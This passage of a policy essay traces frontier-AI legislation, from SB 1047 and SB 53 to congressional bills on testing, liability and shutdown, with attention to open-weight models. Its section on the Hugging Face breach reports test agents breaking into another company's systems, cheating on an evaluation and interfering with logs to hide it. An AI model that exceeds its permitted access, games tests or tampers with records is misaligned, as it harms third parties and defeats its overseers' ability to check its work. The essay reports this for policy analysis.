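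Developers also worried about the bill's requirement that they be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of their models, because they cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Wiener amended the bill to make clear that the requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled.

More changes came in August, in the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, after Anthropic and others had asked for them:

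- Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that they had.
- The state would not create a new agency to oversee frontier models.
- False statements to the state would no longer expose developers to prosecution for perjury.
- The attorney general could seek penalties only after a breach had caused harm or when it posed an imminent threat.
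- The $10 million minimum would protect start-ups that fine-tuned open models.

Under the fourth change, developers would still have had to test their models, but the state could seldom have fined them for skipping the tests until harm had occurred. The maximum fine was also modest, at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

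Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill even after these changes. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that it would harm open-source development and academic research. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing the bill concerned the size and use of models, not their openness. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The point about size was fair, and has grown stronger as developers have learned to train capable models with less computation. But it was an argument for a better threshold, and SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the threshold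 of 10²⁶ operations and dropped most of the duties.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan, published with redactions | Yes | Yes, for large developers |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut down copies the developer controls | Yes | No |
| Annual outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No |
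| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

The second row matters most to an open developer. SB 1047 would have required the company to decide whether altered versions of its model were safe enough, and a court could have disagreed. SB 53 requires the company to explain its approach and follow it.

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that a group of experts, including Li, would advise the state on frontier AI. Its report, published in June 2025, stressed testing before deployment and transparency towards outside evaluators, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Wiener then expanded SB 53 to reflect the report's recommendations. The committee also shaped SB 1047 directly by rewriting its text. Companies that want a bill changed have to persuade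 the committee considering it, which gives the committee a power that the senators who wrote to Meta lacked.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Congress turned its attention from leaked weights to AI agents in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, later told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents for the test. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Painter described the attack as an offshoot of that larger effort.

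Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, House members unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The sponsors were plainly responding to the breach. The FRONTIER Act appeared the same day but was drawn from an earlier draft, the broader Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) had covered that draft on 4 June, almost seven weeks before anyone outside the companies knew about the breach.

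The Senate's formal questions came on 10 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Hawley opened an investigation and wrote to Altman for details, and Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information for judging its models' risks. OpenAI replied that it had already investigated the incident and published a detailed report. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) suggests that the senators were also reacting to news that week that an Anthropic researcher had resigned and accused the leading companies of putting competition ahead of safety.

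Hawley chaired a subcommittee hearing on 30 September, which Altman declined to attend. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday, and that it had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. Executives often prefer private meetings, where they are not under oath.

Hawley's position was "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that negligence, product liability and consumer protection law might already apply. Criminal law was a worse fit, because hacking offences usually require proof of intent and legislators wrote them with people in mind. Ohm wanted strict liability when an AI agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, asked for independent evaluation of models throughout their development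 and internal use. Hobbhahn also wanted developers to keep models' reasoning readable to people, but said researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in ways people could not fully understand.

Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security firm Dragos, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system guided the attacker towards the utility's control network and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. The example supports the NTIA's point that the best place to reduce a risk may be far from the model.

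Most Republicans on the panel were reluctant to regulate. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, while Democrats called for mandatory standards and reviews. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate without controls.

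Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that by the next day Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Hawley had announced the bill the day before the hearing, so the hearing promoted the bill rather than prompting it. On 7 October Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

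The hearing put a detailed, sworn account of the breach into the public record. It did not lead to the White House accord, which the companies had signed the day before, or to the Senate draft on unsafe models that Stan had described two weeks earlier.

### A closed model's failure

The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, a closed developer, so the breach offers little direct evidence about publishing weights. But it does show how one company's control of a model helps investigators. OpenAI knew how many agents it had launched and could examine what they had done. If someone had run the same agents from downloaded weights on private machines, Congress might have had neither logs to ask about nor a chief executive to invite.

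Legal remedies also work differently for open models. On 29 September the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It wants a court order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. If the group won, OpenAI could change how it runs its agents, but a similar order against the developer of an open model would not affect copies that other people run.

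Before introducing the liability bill, Hawley said it would hold developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. That division suits open models fairly well, because the developer and the user are usually different parties. It is harder to say whether publishing the weights of a model with strong hacking skills could itself count as reckless design. Nobody had to settle that question after the Hugging Face breach, so lawmakers could easily pass a rule written for agents without deciding how it applies to open release.

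### The bill for mandatory testing

At the September hearing, Blumenthal urged support for another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he and Hawley had introduced in 2025, before the breach. It would have the Energy Department test any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and nobody could deploy such a model without complying. Biometric Update notes that the bill explicitly counts open-source release as deployment. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

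The testing programme suits open models well. The department would have to test a model's safeguards with attacks at least as strong as those it expected people to try, and arrange independent tests where feasible. With the weights, it could also fine-tune the model as a criminal would. The department seems a reasonable choice, since it runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and has long experience of secret research.

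But the bill requires developers only to take part in testing, not to pass. The department would send the developer a report on the risks, but until a permanent system was in place, it would have no power to act on the findings. A developer that had cooperated fully could apparently publish the weights despite an alarming result. The department would have 360 days to propose the permanent system, which might include licences, and would also have to develop options for nationalisation in case superintelligence seemed likely.

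Daily fines also work differently for open releases. A company that launched a hosted model without testing could end the violation by switching the model off, but a company that published weights could take down only its own page, and other people's copies would remain. If the fines stopped when the page came down, an illegal release could cost as little as one day's penalty. If they continued for as long as copies existed, they could ruin the company without making anyone safer. Congress should set a separate, larger penalty for publishing weights without testing.

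*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026), published the same day, said that consensus was elusive and that Trump still opposed regulation.

### Scandal or groundwork?

Critics often say that members of Congress hold a hearing after an embarrassing incident, denounce the company and move on to the next one. Plenty of evidence supports this criticism. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer, and ABC News notes that Congress did little to follow up.

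| Episode | What set it off | First formal response | Binding law by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Leak of the weights, early 2023 | Senators' letter, about three months later | None from Congress |
| SB 1047 | No single incident | Bill, February 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI's disclosure, July 2026 | House bill, two days later | None from Congress |

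Of the three efforts, only the one that did not begin with a scandal led to a law. Three cases can't establish a rule, and California's Democrats had large majorities while Congress is closely divided. But slowness clearly isn't why Congress's efforts failed to produce a law.

Oversight may still prepare the way for laws that pass much later, and there is some evidence for this too. In 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal asked Meta what risk assessment it had done before release. That September they published a framework that called for licensing advanced AI, and two years later they introduced a bill requiring government tests even for open releases. Each step made the idea more specific. An incident can also give momentum to a bill that has already been drafted. The FRONTIER Act was ready soon after the breach because its sponsors had been working on it for months.

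Preparatory work can also carry mistakes into later legislation. Biden's order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for who had to file reports, and SB 1047, SB 53, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act all use the same number to decide which models they cover. Lawmakers kept it even after the NTIA warned that any such threshold would gradually go out of date.

Waiting for scandals is especially risky with open models, because a law passed after an incident can't recall the weights involved. Committees could use their existing powers better by questioning developers before a release. When Meta said in August 2026 that it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a committee could have asked what tests the company had run on altered versions and what result would have stopped the release, mostly reusing questions Hawley and Blumenthal had written three years earlier.
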